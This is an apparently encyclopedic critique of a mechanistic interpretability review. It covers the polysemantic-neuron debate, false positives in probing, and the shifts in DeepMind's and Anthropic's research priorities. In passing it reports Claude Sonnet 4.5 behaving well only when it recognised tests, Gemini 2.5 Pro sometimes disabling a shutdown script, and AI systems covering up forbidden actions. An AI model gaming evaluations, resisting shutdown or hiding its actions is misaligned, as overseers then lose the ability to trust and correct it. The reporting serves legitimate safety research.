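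If superposition caused networks' vulnerability to adversarial inputs, then adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs designed to fool it, should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it did so only sometimes. The number of effective features fell when the task was hard or the network was small, but it could rise when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, even as the network became harder to fool.

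## Criticism of its framing and coverage

Of the six papers found through web searches, only Rai and colleagues' survey criticises the review directly, for its limited scope and for grouping methods by technique. The searches were for citations rather than criticism, so they could easily have missed a critical forum post or talk. The TMLR referees presumably had objections too, but to drafts that Bereska and Gavves could still change.

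Other researchers have disputed several positions that Bereska and Gavves adopted. These researchers were criticizing the field as a whole or their own earlier work, but their objections affect how far a reader can still rely on the review.

### The claim to be first

Bereska and Gavves call their review "the first comprehensive exploration of mechanistic interpretability research". Its nearest predecessor is *Toward Transparent AI*, Tilman Räuker and colleagues' 2022 survey of more than 300 works on "inner interpretability", or methods that explain a network's internal components. The survey sorts these methods by the part of the network they explain and by whether researchers apply them during or after training. It also recommends using them for reverse engineering, which is how Bereska and Gavves describe mechanistic interpretability.

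Bereska and Gavves acknowledge earlier work. They present mechanistic interpretability as one approach within inner interpretability, refer readers to Räuker and colleagues for a detailed account of the methods, and note that many of the observational methods are older than the field. Their claim to be first is reasonable if it means the first long survey of the research on features, circuits and superposition, together with its safety case. Räuker and colleagues posted their survey about two months before *Toy Models of Superposition* came out, and well before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models. But the claim could mislead a newcomer into thinking nobody had surveyed research on the insides of neural networks before 2024.

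The two concurrent surveys do less to weaken the review's claim to be first, because both are narrower. Bereska and Gavves kept the word "first" when they credited those surveys in August.

### Defining the field by its ambition

Bereska and Gavves distinguish mechanistic interpretability from other interpretability research "primarily" by its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely, along with a strong motivation towards AI safety. They could hardly define it by its tools, since other interpretability researchers also train probes and alter activations. But defining it by its aims has the odd consequence that two people could train the same probe on the same model, and only the one who hoped to understand the whole network for the sake of safety would clearly be doing mechanistic interpretability.

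*Mechanistic?* (2024), by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, is about the wider confusion over how researchers use the word, not about the review. It distinguishes four senses. The narrow technical sense requires a causal claim, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense refers to a particular community that grew up separately from the older interpretability research on language processing, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. Bereska and Gavves's definition mixes these senses, because their demand for causal explanations is technical while the safety motive mostly identifies a community. They do call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers haven't yet agreed on basic concepts.

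Since then, two of the best-known teams in the field have moved away from the ambition. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Arthur Conmy, who had given Bereska and Gavves feedback on the review, co-wrote the post.

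Their main example comes from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then found a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. This didn't require anything close to a complete account of the model. Sparse autoencoders, which many had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did no better than this simple method.

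Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and were disappointed with the results. They had predicted that a probe built on an autoencoder's features would generalise better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but say the approximation error is far too large for the method to count as reverse engineering. Bereska and Gavves classify sparse autoencoders as "comprehensive" in their taxonomy. That term describes the method's aim, so it is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' judgement, but it now seems to overstate what the method achieves.

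The DeepMind team sometimes studied a model without looking at its internals. When told that it would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Bereska and Gavves would call this approach behavioural interpretability. Nanda and colleagues agree that their new programme isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and add that the field has no agreed definition of the term. They now include any work that aims at understanding or uses a model's internals, so their scope also covers steering a model without understanding it.

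Readers of the post disagreed about what the change meant. One commenter objected that nobody could have predicted how the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, would pay off. Another, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years. Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that the ambitious programme would succeed with more time, and they want some researchers to continue it. They guess that networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main influences on behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Researchers have made progress on understanding the legible structure but very little on the rules of thumb. If the guess is right, complete reverse engineering could remain out of reach even as partial explanations become more useful.

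Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring what they write may stop working. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was computing during such incidents.

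Neither team was responding to the review. Both kept the safety motive in its definition but gave up or postponed the ambition of complete understanding in order to serve that motive better. Bereska and Gavves had anticipated some of the difficulty, writing that extending comprehensive circuit analysis from small models to the broader behaviour of large ones "remains challenging". But they made complete understanding the field's defining feature, which left it unclear where the field's most practical work belongs.

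### Polysemantic neurons

Later research has undermined the review's account of neurons more than any other part of it. Bereska and Gavves reject neurons as the basic units of a network because so many of them seem to be polysemantic, especially in transformers. Several groups challenged this view in 2026 by disputing evidence that the review repeated and the whole field had relied on.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in an overlapping combination of neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this, and knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is stored and recovered this way.

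Cammarata also retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained largely interpretable. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while a larger model had separate neurons for different cars. The superposition hypothesis instead predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated concepts together.

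Cammarata gives preliminary figures for language models from audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

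Better tools and newer models explain some of that difference, but the percentage also depends on what counts as a single function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one concept growing offshoots, like a tree, but a stricter judge could call the first and last uses unrelated. Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also favours the optimistic conclusion. A neuron whose positive activations tracked ships and whose negative activations tracked tax law would count as two clean poles, though Bereska and Gavves would call it polysemantic. Cammarata warns readers not to treat the percentage as precise.

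Shone and Dunlap avoid some of this difficulty by asking what a neuron adds to the model's output, where earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts on two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron is polysemantic if one classifies neurons by their inputs, as Bereska and Gavves do, but not if one classifies them by their effects.

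Shone and Dunlap based their 1% estimate on such effects, and counted only unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at the same time. The estimate could therefore miss a neuron that added one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others. They also switched neurons off to see how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as the older picture would suggest, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

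Other evidence concerns how many neurons matter at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those sub-networks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

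Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). These tests are harder than asking whether a description sounds plausible. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

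Their sparsity result comes from one model, which prompted a reply on the forum LessWrong. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1, in the other three families of models that don't use a mixture of experts. In Tigges and colleagues' model, the share was about 12% when the group ranked all the active neurons together, including those in a sub-network that is always on.

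An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons is hardly simple, even if each neuron has one clear function. That makes a large model hard to understand completely, but it is little evidence about polysemanticity, since a neuron could fire rarely and still have several unrelated functions. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure.

These studies also don't establish whether superposition occurs elsewhere in a model. Bereska and Gavves distinguish activations with a "privileged basis", where the architecture gives individual neurons a special role, from those without one. A function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with individual neurons. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, where no such function singles out particular directions. Features could overlap there even if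 almost every neuron responded to only one feature.

Bereska and Gavves had asked for this kind of research. They noted that most work on superposition used simplified models, called it "crucial" to understand superposition in practical transformers, and wanted researchers to try to refute the superposition hypothesis. The new results answer a question the review left open, though its chapter on core concepts reads as if the case against neurons were largely settled. The frequency of polysemantic neurons is now in dispute.

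### How much the evidence shows

A more general worry is whether the field's methods can tell a real explanation from a spurious one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The scientists had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

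Méloux and colleagues did much the same with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones, so the network had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for components of the activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several components passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. About ten out of 200 unrelated components would pass by chance, and a standard correction removes most such results.

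The correction doesn't help as easily with their other result. A simple probe predicted the sentiment of the reviews from the random network's activations with better than trivial accuracy, probably because a random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and words such as "terrible" predict a bad review. The probe found real information that the network hadn't learned to compute. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and report how much better the trained one does.

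Bereska and Gavves warned that a probe's success may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. They suggested that the linear representation hypothesis could address this problem by justifying the use of only simple linear probes. The BERT experiment shows why using a simple probe isn't enough to avoid the problem.

Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, and others in which causal abstraction produced explanations of random networks. The second finding is awkward for the review, where causal abstraction is the strictest of three tests of an explanation.

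They trace many of these failures to non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. If either of two components is enough for a model to answer "Paris", disabling one alone changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that it doesn't matter. Patching in either one restores the answer, so two researchers could each find a different circuit and think they had explained the behaviour. Testing more prompts wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations, but disabling both components might. Bereska and Gavves describe such backup components, but as a complication for patching, not as a reason to doubt that a unique explanation exists. Méloux and colleagues, who doubt this more seriously, would stop looking for the one true algorithm and judge an explanation by how well it predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it.

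In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their different methods had prevented a proper comparison. A survey can easily repeat such a conflict without resolving it, since survey authors seldom rerun the experiments. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could add replications, negative results and criticism at any time after publication, with a system for tracking which claims depend on which arguments. Fazl Barez, who led the 2026 survey closest to the review, also co-authored the paper.

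Bereska and Gavves had already made some of the same complaints, and neither paper is a reply to their review. They warned about cherry-picked examples, small models and easy tasks, and asked for benchmarks with known answers. Their warnings would apply to many of the failures that Méloux and colleagues collect. However, the warnings come in the review's later chapters, after it has presented many findings with little comment on how well they had been tested. Someone who read only the chapters on concepts and methods would be too confident in the results.

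### Vision and reinforcement learning

Bereska and Gavves admitted that the field had neglected vision and reinforcement learning. The neglect of vision turned out to matter because Cammarata got some of the strongest evidence against the accepted account of superposition from retrained image models.

Reinforcement learning has become even more important now that developers use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. By late 2025, Nanda and colleagues thought researchers could have a large impact much more easily by studying these models than by working on sparse autoencoders, which far more people had already explored. The review was right about where the field should go next, but readers who want to understand current models will find little in it about how reinforcement learning changes them.
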